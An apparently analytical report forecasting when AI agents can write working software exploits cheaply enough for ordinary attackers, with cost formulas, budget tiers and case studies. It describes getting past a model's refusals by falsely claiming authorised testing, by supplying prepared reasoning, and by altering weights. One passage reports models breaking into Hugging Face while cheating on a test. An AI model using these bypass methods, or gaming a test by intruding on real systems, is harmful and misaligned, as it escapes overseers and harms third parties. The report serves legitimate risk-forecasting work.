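# Forecasting when autonomous exploitation becomes cheap enough for ordinary attackers

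## The event to be forecast and the terms it needs

Autonomous exploitation means that an AI agent produces and runs a working attack on a piece of software with no human help after the first instruction. Writing such attacks used to take years of training, and many of the people who could do it worked for states, security companies or organised criminals. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to do this work. The US National Academies' rapid review *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that AI lowers both the cost of sophisticated attacks and the expertise they require. Its panel also found no widely accepted way to measure these AI abilities or track them over time.

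The task is to forecast when autonomous exploitation will be within reach of an ordinary attacker, meaning a person or small group with modest money and skill and no backing from a state or AI laboratory. Without an agreed measure of when this has happened, two forecasters can differ by years merely because they have different events in mind.

### From flaw to fix

Folio is an imaginary program that offices use to read documents. Its code is public, like that of many real programs. One of its programmers forgets to include a check for malformed pictures, so a document containing one can make Folio do things the computer's owner never allowed. This kind of mistake is called a vulnerability, and it may stay in the code for years without harming anyone.

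In March a thief notices the mistake and prepares a document that uses it to take control of Folio on any machine where someone opens the file. That document is an exploit. But Folio runs inside a sandbox, a compartment in which the operating system isolates a program from the rest of the computer. To reach the office's files, the thief needs a second exploit, against the sandbox, and the two together form an exploit chain. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a real chain of three vulnerabilities that the security company XBOW used to escape the sandbox of Google's Chrome browser.

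In March, Folio's maker has not published a fix, so the vulnerability is a zero-day. In May an outside researcher reports it. On 10 May a Folio programmer adds a fix to the public code, and on 31 May the company sends the fixed version to its users. The three weeks between those dates are the patch gap. From June the vulnerability is an N-day, meaning that it is public and has a fix but can still be exploited on every machine whose owner has not installed the new version.

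The patch gap matters because a correction shows a careful reader where the mistake was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They tested this at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company announced in April 2026 and kept from general release. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, the model worked from 18 Firefox patches and produced eight working exploits, the earliest within an hour. The Firefox release with that fix was still 18 days away. (Xiao and colleagues use "patch gap" more loosely, for the whole time in which some devices lack the fix. The narrow sense suits a forecaster better, because it has a start and an end that anyone can look up.)

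Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate abilities. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws worried them less than its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. News that a model "found 500 vulnerabilities" therefore doesn't answer the forecast's main question, which is about exploitation.

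### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory for long jobs, and some way to check whether an attempt worked. Exploitation suits this arrangement unusually well because success is easy to check, for example by whether the exploit opened a protected file, and because an agent can fail hundreds of times without human supervision.

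The harness can matter about as much as the model. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compares Anthropic's Opus with several open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The open-weight models trailed on harder programs, and a good harness closed most of the gap. A price for a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which harness the model ran in and who paid to build it.

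Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The security company Forescout lists Claude Opus 4.6 at up to $25 per million output tokens, while Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives $3 for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models matched the closed models of about four months earlier on cyber tests, at a fraction of the cost. Agents use tens of millions of tokens because they reread their own history at every step, but providers charge far less for input than for output. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes a run in which an agent used 50 million tokens in just over three hours at a cost of about $50, or $1 per million.

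### One phrase, many events

Someone thinking of smart contracts (small programs on a blockchain that hold and move money) could say that autonomous exploitation became cheap enough for ordinary attackers in October 2025. That month, Anthropic ran two agents in simulation against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two zero-days and wrote exploits worth $3,694, and the one running OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for $3,476 in model costs.

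For Firefox, a better date is October 2026. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, to exploit Firefox's patch gap. The model compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each once the researchers had the test environment running. The same team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome without success, so even "browsers" is too broad a category for a single date.

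The scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) vary by type of attacker, target, method of attack, intent and strength of defence. A forecast of cost can adapt this list by leaving out intent and method and treating the strength of defence as part of the target, since a browser or a phone comes with its defences built in. Besides the attacker and the target, the forecast needs to fix two more terms, the degree of autonomy (how much the machine does alone) and what counts as proof.

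Targets differ in how much code an attacker must understand and how many defenses remain after the attacker exploits a flaw. Smart contracts are short and public. Website plugins, which are add-ons for a site's publishing software, are often written by very small teams. Office network devices and servers run bigger programs, are exposed to the internet, and depend on someone in the office to install updates. Browsers have sandboxes, large security teams and automatic updates, and phones have all of these and further protections. Heelan's $50 run attacked QuickJS, a real JavaScript interpreter, but he estimates that the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex.

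Autonomy ranges from an AI that advises a person, to agents that people direct, to an agent that works alone after the first instruction. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that criminals' and spies' use of AI crossed most of that range in less than a year. XBOW's Chrome exploit chain, which the company built in six days in August 2026, belongs in the middle because its staff split the work into parallel campaigns with narrow goals instead of asking one agent for the whole exploit. This distinction matters to the forecast because an ordinary attacker has no such staff.

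The forecast also needs a standard of proof. A laboratory demonstration shows that someone with the right model can carry out autonomous exploitation. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports several such demonstrations by Anthropic, including one that extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone in a controlled test. Availability is a stricter standard, which requires that an outsider could get the same model and do the same. In August 2026 the research institute Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic kept the strongest cyber abilities behind access programmes, and that open-weight models had not yet reached that level. Ament and colleagues' Firefox result meets the availability standard, since anyone can download GLM-5.3, and no provider's safeguards stopped the team when they rented it.

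The strictest standard is use against real victims. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that on 31 August 2026 a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI to develop, test and run exploits against PaperCut, a print-management program for offices. GreyNoise, which monitors attackers through a network of decoy machines, counted 440 compromised installations in 48 countries. Markovic (2026) reports that 395 organizations were breached. It is less clear how much the attacker steered the agents, so the case is stronger evidence of use against real victims than of full autonomy.

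### Who the attackers are and what they can spend

Zhang argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before they test a model, because a result means little unless we know whose abilities it represents. A price also has to be judged relative to the attacker, since a thousand dollars is negligible for a state but a serious expense for a teenager.

The best-known scale comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces five levels from a 2024 RAND report, each with a number of people, a length of time and a maximum budget for one operation. In the table, each level's maximum budget is also the minimum for the next level, except where an assumed row comes between them.

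| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Sourced: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
| Lone professional | One capable person, several weeks | $1,000 to $10,000 | Sourced: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
| Small criminal group | Two to five people, several weeks | $10,000 to $50,000 | Assumption |
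| Criminal syndicate | About ten professionals, several months | $50,000 to $1 million | Ceiling sourced: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues; floor assumed |
| AI laboratory | Own staff, own models | $1 million to $100 million | Assumption |
| Leading state agency | About 100 people, a year | $1 million to $10 million | Sourced: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
| State's top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, years | $10 million to $1 billion | Sourced: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |

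"Ordinary attacker" covers the hobbyist, the lone professional and the small group. The small group's row is the least certain. RAND's scale jumps from $10,000 to $1 million, so the row's $50,000 ceiling comes from the top of Zhang's "low" money tier. But Zhang's own example of a small gang, five people out for quick profit, is one tier higher, at $50,000 to $1 million. A forecaster who accepts that classification can raise the limit for ordinary attackers twentyfold and will get an earlier date. Zhang also puts the Conti ransomware group's campaigns at $1 million to $10 million, above RAND's ceiling for syndicates. For laboratories, the upper end comes from the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic committed to its restricted release of Mythos Preview. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, repeats that figure.

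RAND defined its levels to help defenders plan. Zhang fitted tiers to recorded spending, mainly from forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and later checked them against the prices of computing and hacking tools. None of these numbers comes from a survey of what hackers spend. The ranges are precise enough to distinguish $1,000 from $100,000, but they cannot support a forecast that depends on the difference between $8,000 and $12,000.

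Attackers with the same budget can also differ in skill. A hobbyist with $1,000 may be unable to build a harness that a lone professional could put together in a week, though the difference largely disappears once somebody publishes the harness. The tool is also not enough to identify who is using it. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's analysts see both state-backed and criminal groups adopting such systems.

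### The grid, and two questions to score

Combining five targets, three degrees of autonomy, three kinds of ordinary attacker and three standards of proof gives 135 distinct events, each with its own date. The table sorts the cases above by target and standard of proof, and its cells note autonomy and cost. A dash marks a cell with no case.

| Target | Laboratory demonstration | Available to anyone | Used in real attacks |
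|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Agents alone, $3,476 (Anthropic) | The same test: GPT-5 was on general sale | – |
| Website plugin | – | – | – |
| Office network device or server | Attacker's own test network (GreyNoise) | – | PaperCut, 440 installations, one operator's agents (GreyNoise) |
| Browser | Chrome, people directing agents (Dolan-Gavitt) | Firefox, agent alone, about $1,000 after set-up (Ament and colleagues) | – |
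| Phone | Locked Pixel 9 (Ticong) | – | – |

A question precise enough to score picks one setting for each of the four and adds a date and a way of settling the answer. Here is one that already has an answer:

> By 31 October 2026, will any organisation have published a test in which an agent running an open-weight model read a file from the computer of someone who merely visited a web page in the then-newest release of Firefox? The agent must have had no human help after the first instruction, and model costs must have been $10,000 or less per working exploit, not counting set-up.

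If set-up costs are excluded, the answer is yes, because Ament and colleagues published on 30 October with a cost of about $1,000. Their total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000, including the experiments that went into building a realistic offline test environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six compromised releases, so counting set-up changes the answer to no. The lower figure fits an attacker who inherits a finished harness, and the higher one fits an attacker who starts from nothing. The team had set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

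An open question, about the hardest standard of proof:

> Will a person or group without state or laboratory backing use an exploit to break into the computers of at least ten real users of the then-newest release of Chrome between 1 January and 31 December 2027? An agent running an open-weight model must have produced the exploit with no human help after the first instruction. The answer is yes only if Google or the national cyber-security agency of the United States or the United Kingdom confirms all of this in a public report by 31 March 2028.

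The question sets no dollar limit because investigators seldom see an attacker's financial records. The requirements that the attacker use an open-weight model and have no backing are imperfect substitutes for a budget limit, since a rich syndicate could also meet them. The minimum of ten victims excludes attacks on a researcher's test machine. The extra three months allow time for slow investigations. Attacks that nobody detects, or that nobody can trace to an agent, count as "no", so the question will tend to date the event later than it happened.

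### How such questions go wrong

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exercises with automatic marking, cause the most confusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one with 70 narrow tasks, allowing five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This is a sound way to compare models, but the test has no defender who might notice four failed attempts before the fifth succeeds. Raw counts can mislead even more. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) reports that in the paper behind CyberGym, another benchmark, manual checking reduced 759 crashes to 9 confirmed zero-days. Some tests, such as ExploitBench, come closer to the event because models must develop exploits for real vulnerabilities. Among the models Z.ai tested on it, GLM-5.3 trailed only two closed American ones, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A high score on ExploitBench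 is a reason to expect attacks, but it is not itself an attack.

The cost of a working exploit is total spending, including failed runs, set-up and checking, divided by the number of exploits that work. Another common mistake is to count only the successful run. Heelan's successful run cost about $50, but he had four agents running at once and puts the true cost nearer $150. The blogger lucavauda cites a larger gap from Anthropic's figures, in which finding a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The average run cost less than $20, but nobody could have bought the result for that amount, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

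A loosely worded question can also resolve "yes" without a human attacker. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that two of its own models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, chaining at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. That incident would have resolved the question "Will an AI autonomously hack a company using zero-days by the end of 2026?" It is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary attacker can afford.

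At the other extreme, some predictions are too vague for any event to settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports talk at a small conference that the internet would become a severely hostile place within six to twelve months. Many people there expected it, and they may well be right, but no one can judge the prediction until "severely hostile" is defined by a number of victims or a sum of losses.

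Even a well-worded question needs a named source to settle it, because accounts of the same attack can conflict. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days*, calls the PaperCut flaws zero-days. Ezra and Zhang (2026), writing for an investment firm in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, say the flaws had been public for four days when the attacker's agents wrote the exploits. Both descriptions can be true only if PaperCut's maker had announced the flaws but not yet published a fix. The answer to a question about "zero-days" would depend on that detail. Release dates can also be unclear. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but according to noze, nobody could download it yet on 18 August.

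## Measuring what an autonomous exploit costs now

Published prices for an exploit that an AI agent built range from under $3 to nearly $18,000, and one team spent about $100,000 on Chrome without getting an exploit at all. Much of this range comes from what the researchers counted as a cost, and from how much of the work they did before the agent started. A single formula makes the figures easier to compare:

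> Cost per working exploit = a/p + F/N + v

Here *a* is the computing cost of one attempt, and *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a working exploit. *F* is the setup cost, mainly for building and testing the harness, and *N* is the number of exploits that share that cost. *v* is the cost of human checking per working exploit.

Suppose a thief attacks Folio, the imaginary document reader. Each attempt costs $50 in tokens and one in five succeeds, so the thief spends an average of $250 on attempts for each working exploit. The harness cost $2,000 to build and will be used on ten programs, which adds $200. A friend charges $30 to confirm that the exploit works on an ordinary office computer. The total is $480, but counting only the successful run would give $50.

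The first term is an average, because an event with chance *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average. A thief with little money could run out before any attempt succeeds. If the thief can afford only ten attempts, all ten have an 11% chance of failing. To be 95% sure of at least one exploit, the thief needs money for 14 attempts, which is $700 instead of the average $250.

Dividing by *p* also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is seldom true. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox patches, asking only for a crash, a step short of an exploit. The model succeeded all 50 times on seven of the patches and less consistently on the rest. An attacker who will take any victim can abandon the harder flaws and pay less than the average cost, but one who needs to break into a particular company may fail no matter how much they spend.

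Scoring rules can also distort *p*. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of GLM-5.3 by the security company Aikido. The model found 25 of 32 known vulnerabilities (78%) in at least one of three runs. Attackers pay for each run, and a single run would succeed only about 40% of the time if every run had the same chance on every flaw.

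ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, errs in the other direction by counting only exploits that use the flaw its designers intended. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview broke into 157 of the targets through the intended flaw, and 226 when any flaw counted. Real attackers can use any flaw, so the larger number is better for estimating cost, and using it lowers the estimated cost per exploit by about 30%.

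### Firefox for $1,000 or $18,000

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are the most useful case for estimating costs, because Ament and colleagues published both the running cost and the cost of the research. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of their full report, the model received the Firefox release under attack, a few simple tools, and whatever information was public by the release date. The first instruction told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and it had no help after that.

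Mozilla, Firefox's maker, describes such security fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM-5.3 had to work out which changes repaired security flaws, choose which flaws to use and combine them into an attack. An attempt succeeded only if opening a web page was enough to send the attacker a file from the visitor's computer. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12.

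If the $100,000 research bill counts as set-up and the six exploits share it, each one costs nearly $18,000, including about $1,000 in running costs. If a thousand exploits share the bill, each costs about $1,100. (The research bill already includes the six successful attacks, so the first figure counts about $6,000 twice. Removing the overlap gives roughly $16,700, but the bill was itself only "more than" $100,000.)

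A thousand exploits is a realistic output for a large operation. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reports that the model developed 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Producing a thousand for Firefox alone makes little sense, because an attacker needs only one working exploit per release. Mozilla now ships an update every week, so a thousand releases would take 19 years. An attacker who produced one exploit for each weekly release for a year would pay about $2,900 per exploit. To get down to $1,100, the attacker must reuse the harness on many other programs or use one that somebody else has published.

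The $100,000 is also an uncertain guide to what an attacker would spend on set-up. Researchers need an offline environment to test past releases fairly, but an attacker targeting today's Firefox can use the internet. On the other hand, the figure includes only API charges and excludes the working time of the seven people who wrote the study.

The $1,000 may not include failed attempts. Ament and colleagues write that this is what it cost "to successfully attack each Firefox version", which could mean the successful attempt alone or everything spent on that version after set-up. Token prices allow a rough estimate of the cost of one full attempt. Heelan's agent used about 16 million tokens an hour in the $50 run against QuickJS, and at that pace a full 48-hour attempt would use nearly 800 million. Techmeme's *Z.ai prices GLM-5.3 API access* gives the model's price as $1.40 per million input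 tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Almost all of an agent's tokens are input, so a full attempt would cost about $1,100 without discounts.

This is close enough to $1,000 to suggest that the published figure might cover only one long attempt. But providers often discount text that a model rereads, so the same money could pay for several attempts. A forecaster should therefore treat $1,000 as the low end. If it covers one attempt and half of all attempts fail, the running cost is $2,000. The figure of nearly $18,000 is safer as a high estimate because that research bill includes the failed attempts.

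The success rate of six out of six is also less reliable than it looks. The attacks on the most recent releases all depended on the same unpublished vulnerability, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered in every attempt, according to KIberblick. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", so the $1,000 price applies to Firefox as it was until 26 October. An attack on a later release may cost more, at least with the same model.

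Ament and colleagues spent $100,000 on Chrome without a success, so *p* is unknown and the formula can't give a cost per exploit. The failure does allow a rough estimate of the minimum cost. Suppose the money paid for *n* equal attempts, each with the same chance of success. If that chance had been above 3/*n*, at least one success would have been more than 95% likely. The chance is therefore probably below 3/*n*, which puts the cost per exploit above a third of the total spending, or about $33,000, regardless of the number of attempts.

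A lone professional with $10,000 could not afford that minimum, though a small criminal group with $50,000 might. It applies only to GLM-5.3 in this harness, and attempts at the same program are never fully independent. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into the failure, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due for release in early November.

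### Chrome for $20.40

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a result that seems to contradict this one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) assessed the same family of models. According to Antipov, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash the details of two known Chrome vulnerabilities, and the model combined them into a reliable exploit chain in eight hours. It needed about 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, and the computing cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

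The smaller model succeeded so cheaply because it had a much easier job. Anthropic's researcher had already picked two flaws, and Flash only had to exploit them and make the exploits work together. Epoch AI's agent had to search through public fixes itself, recognise the ones that mattered, and assemble an attack that worked on the newest release.

Flash's attack used two N-day flaws, so it works only on computers that have missed an update, whereas Epoch AI's team was trying to attack computers with every available update installed. Epoch AI also required a stolen file as proof, and Antipov mentions no such requirement for the Flash test.

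The $20.40 is the price of one successful run. It excludes failed runs and the cost of choosing two suitable flaws. The second omission may matter more, since a hobbyist may not know which flaws fit together. Even if only one run in ten had worked, the computing would have cost only $204 per exploit.

Anthropic also ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which gives a better idea of how often such attempts fail. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Cheng and colleagues explain that, for each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to look for the flaw. It then has 300 turns to build an exploit. A full score requires control of V8, which is comparable to taking over one browser tab. The test doesn't include Chrome's outer sandbox.

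GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, or 14%. A difference of six could easily be chance, so a forecaster can treat the two models as equally likely to succeed. At 12%, an attacker needs about eight attempts on average to get an exploit, and 24 to be 95% sure of one. If every attempt cost as much as the Flash run, an exploit would cost about $170 on average, but this figure is only illustrative because it combines one model's price with another's success rate.

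The benchmark has only 41 flaws, so at least nine of GLM-5.3's 50 successes were on flaws it had already exploited. An attacker who wants several distinct exploits will therefore pay more for each than *a/p* suggests.

The older GLM-5.2 scored near zero on the same benchmark. Z.ai charges the same price per token for both models, according to Techmeme, so an attempt costs about the same unless the newer model uses far more tokens. But the newer model succeeds more often, so exploits that the older one could rarely produce at any price are now affordable, a change that a forecaster watching only token prices would have missed.

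GLM-5.3 did less well on a harder in-house test, which used programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks open-source software for flaws. It took full control of the target program in 4% of runs, or about 25 attempts per success, compared with 6%, or about 17 attempts, for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 100 tasks.

In another experiment, one of Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Linux version of a popular browser without pointing it to any flaws. Within a day the model found several zero-days and combined them so that a web page could read any file on the visitor's computer. Antipov gives no price for this, and Anthropic did not name the browser. Still, because the model found the flaws without help, the result is a good reason not to treat Epoch AI's failure on Chrome as a lasting limit.

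Safeguards can raise the cost of an exploit, but they add little for GLM-5.3. The standard version refused every direct order to attack a remote system. It began the task in 64% of trials when the researchers falsely described the work as authorised testing, and in 92% when they supplied a line of reasoning prepared in advance. After they altered the model's weights, it never refused. The alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth roughly $4,400, and barely affected the model's abilities.

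That $4,400 is part of *F* in the formula. It adds $733 per exploit when spread over six exploits and $4.40 when spread over a thousand. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model that someone else has already altered avoids this cost. Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise and didn't need to alter the model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to a rival's weak safeguards. But its high estimate of GLM-5.3's abilities has independent support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

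### What Mythos Preview's results cost

The most detailed cost figure for exploits by Mythos Preview comes from an experiment on Windows. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model worked from the compiled program before and after each fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's public notice. It also had a test machine to run its attempts on. Its task was to start from an ordinary user's account and gain full control of the computer.

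Mythos Preview had three attempts at each vulnerability and produced eight distinct exploits for $15,700, or about $1,960 each. If that sum covers all 63 attempts, each attempt cost about $250. Software reran every exploit on a fresh machine, and another AI model looked for signs of cheating, so human checking added little to the cost.

The model crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 vulnerabilities, at a total cost of about $2,200, or $122 per crash. An exploit cost about 16 times as much, so a price per "bug" or "proof of concept", which may mean no more than a crash, is a poor substitute for a price per exploit.

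Finding an unknown flaw can cost more than exploiting a known one. Finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000, roughly ten times as much as a Windows exploit. That covered only the search, so turning the flaw into an attack would have added to the cost.

An ordinary attacker, who has no access to Mythos Preview, could not have repeated the Windows experiment at that price. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic does sell, produced no working exploit in the same test, even with its safeguards off. Other models may do better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

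A Windows exploit of this kind is also only part of an attack. The attacker first needs a way to run programs on the victim's computer. Xiao and colleagues add that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take more time and money.

### Cheap scans and costlier finds

The lowest published prices come from smaller targets, and some cover an attempt whether or not it finds anything. In Anthropic's simulated attack on 2,849 smart contracts, the agent running GPT-5 spent an average of $1.22 per contract. The total was $3,476, or $1,738 for each of its two finds. In terms of the formula, the cost per attempt was very low, but the success rate was only about 1 in 1,400.

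The two exploits brought in an average of $1,847 in simulated revenue, for an average profit of $109. That margin is too small to rely on. With only two successes, the true success rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and a standard 95% interval puts the cost per successful exploit between about $480 and $14,000. Anthropic's figure also leaves out set-up and human checking, either of which could turn the profit into a loss.

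Revenue depends even more on which contracts the researchers choose. Cheng and colleagues later tested Mythos Preview on contracts that thieves had already robbed in 2026. The model exploited all of them in simulation, for a total of $35 million. Those contracts were known to be flawed and to hold a lot of money, so the total is a poor guide to what an attacker would earn by scanning new ones.

One study of website plugins put the computing cost at about $20 per flaw, plus 30 to 60 minutes of human checking. The checking costs more than the computing if the checker's time is worth more than $40 an hour. It can also take much longer when most of what a model reports is worthless. Only one in 84 of the CyberGym crashes that noze cites was a confirmed zero-day. At ten minutes per crash, a person would spend 14 hours checking for each zero-day confirmed.

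Exploits are easier to check than flaws. The security company LaunchSafe relied on this when it tested its agent on 104 small web applications, each with a flaw that the benchmark's designers had planted. In each application, the company hid a random code that the agent could obtain only by breaking in. Narisetty and Kore (2026) report in *Mako* that the agent obtained all 104 codes for $478.99, or $4.61 each.

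Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, handled most of the work, and the agent usually needed only about seven steps. It needed so few because it had around 180 ready-made tools, about 50 of which LaunchSafe built or improved during the same campaign. On the hardest applications it typically needed two steps, because a suitable tool already existed. Tools like these move spending from *a/p* to *F*, because the company does the difficult work once and every later attempt costs less.

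Narisetty and Kore conclude that exploitation becomes much easier once an agent has the right tool and can find it. They may be right, but LaunchSafe improved the tools by studying failures on the same applications it then used to measure success. An attacker should expect a lower success rate on unfamiliar websites, which would raise the price above $4.61.

Quantro, also a vendor, reports the lowest figure, a median cost of $2.83, with a 72% success rate on 3,029 N-days. The median is a reasonable guide to the typical cost, but it barely reflects the most expensive exploits. If one exploit in a hundred cost $2,000, as the Windows exploits did, the average would rise by $20 while the median stayed almost the same. An attacker also pays for failures, which made up the other 28%.

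In 2024, academic researchers already put the cost of exploiting a known flaw with GPT-4 at $8.80. Models and their prices have changed so much since then that the figure is now only of historical interest.

The table sorts these results by target. A dash marks a target for which none of the tests above provides a price.

| Target | The agent's task | Cost per working exploit | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
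| Smart contract | Find and exploit an unknown flaw | $1,738 (Anthropic) | Set-up, human checking |
| Website plugin | Find a flaw | About $20 per flaw | 30 to 60 minutes of checking |
| Small web application | Find and exploit a planted flaw | $4.61 (Narisetty and Kore; vendor's figure) | Any separate cost of building the tools |
| Various programs | Exploit an N-day | Median of $2.83 (Quantro; vendor's figure) | Most of the effect of very expensive cases |
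| Office network device or server | – | – | – |
| Windows computer | Gain full control from an ordinary account, using a known flaw | About $1,960 (Xiao and colleagues) | Getting onto the computer in the first place |
| Firefox, releases up to 26 October 2026 | Choose flaws from public fixes and build a complete attack | About $1,000, or nearly $18,000 with set-up shared by six (Ament and colleagues) | Researchers' time; possibly failed attempts in the lower figure |
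| Chrome, with two known flaws supplied | Combine the flaws into an exploit chain | $20.40 for one success (Antipov) | Failed runs, choice of flaws, 20 minutes of attention |
| Chrome, current release | Choose flaws from public fixes and build a complete attack | No success for about $100,000; probably above $33,000 (Ament and colleagues) | Researchers' time |
| Phone | – | – | – |

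## Projecting how fast the cost falls

In October 2026, GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 of computing to break into a Firefox release, which is the most a hobbyist can spend on one operation. To forecast when the same job will cost $50, it helps to split the computing cost into three quantities. An attempt costs the number of tokens the agent uses, *T*, times the average price of a token, *P*. Only a proportion *p* of attempts succeed, so:

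> Computing cost per working exploit = (T × P)/p

The cost falls when agents need fewer tokens, when tokens get cheaper, or when more attempts succeed. Token prices have fallen fairly steadily, but the success rate can jump from one model to the next, as it did on ExploitBench between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A forecaster should therefore project the success rate separately.

### From a rate of fall to a date

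Suppose the cost starts at C0 and falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it is C0 divided by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times. Setting this equal to a target cost C* and taking natural logarithms gives the crossing time, the number of years until the cost reaches the target:

> t = ln(C0/C*)/ln(g)

A twentyfold fall, from $1,000 to $50, takes 2.7 years if costs fall threefold a year, 1.7 years at sixfold and 1.3 years at tenfold. Starting from the end of October 2026, the cost would reach $50 in July 2029, July 2028 or February 2028, respectively.

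An error in the starting cost changes the projected date less than an error in the rate of decline. If the published figure for the Firefox attack left out failed attempts and the true cost was $2,000, the date is four to eight months later. If the cost falls threefold a year instead of tenfold, the date is 17 months later.

The formula applies only to costs that fall as computing gets cheaper. If $30 of the $1,000 pays a person to check the exploit, and that wage stays the same, the computing cost has to fall from $970 to $20 for the total to reach $50. At a sixfold drop each year, this takes 2.2 years instead of 1.7. If checking costs $50 or more, the total never reaches $50.

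### Cheaper tokens and cheaper answers

The price of a token has fallen more slowly than most headlines about AI costs suggest. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price halves every 1.10 years for economy models, a 1.9-fold fall each year, and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, a 1.6-fold fall each year.

Prices fell faster during 2026. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp in which the effective price firms paid per token fell 41% between March and September. At that rate, the price would fall nearly threefold in a year. This average can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models, so it is a weak guide to the price of any one model. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that several public price indexes fell in the months before October but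 that no single token price captures all use.

An attacker cares less about the price of a token than about the price of a given level of ability. Epoch AI measured this by choosing a score on a benchmark and recording the cheapest model that reached it at each date. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and correctly answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53% correctly for $0.12 per million tokens. In Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score falls by a factor of 40 each year. For other scores and benchmarks, the yearly factor ranges from 9 to 900.

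These figures are probably too high for a forecast made in late 2026. The study covers Epoch AI's data from April 2023 to March 2025, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls came in the last year of the data and might not persist. The study also compared prices per token. Newer "reasoning" models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so a question can cost more even when each token costs less.

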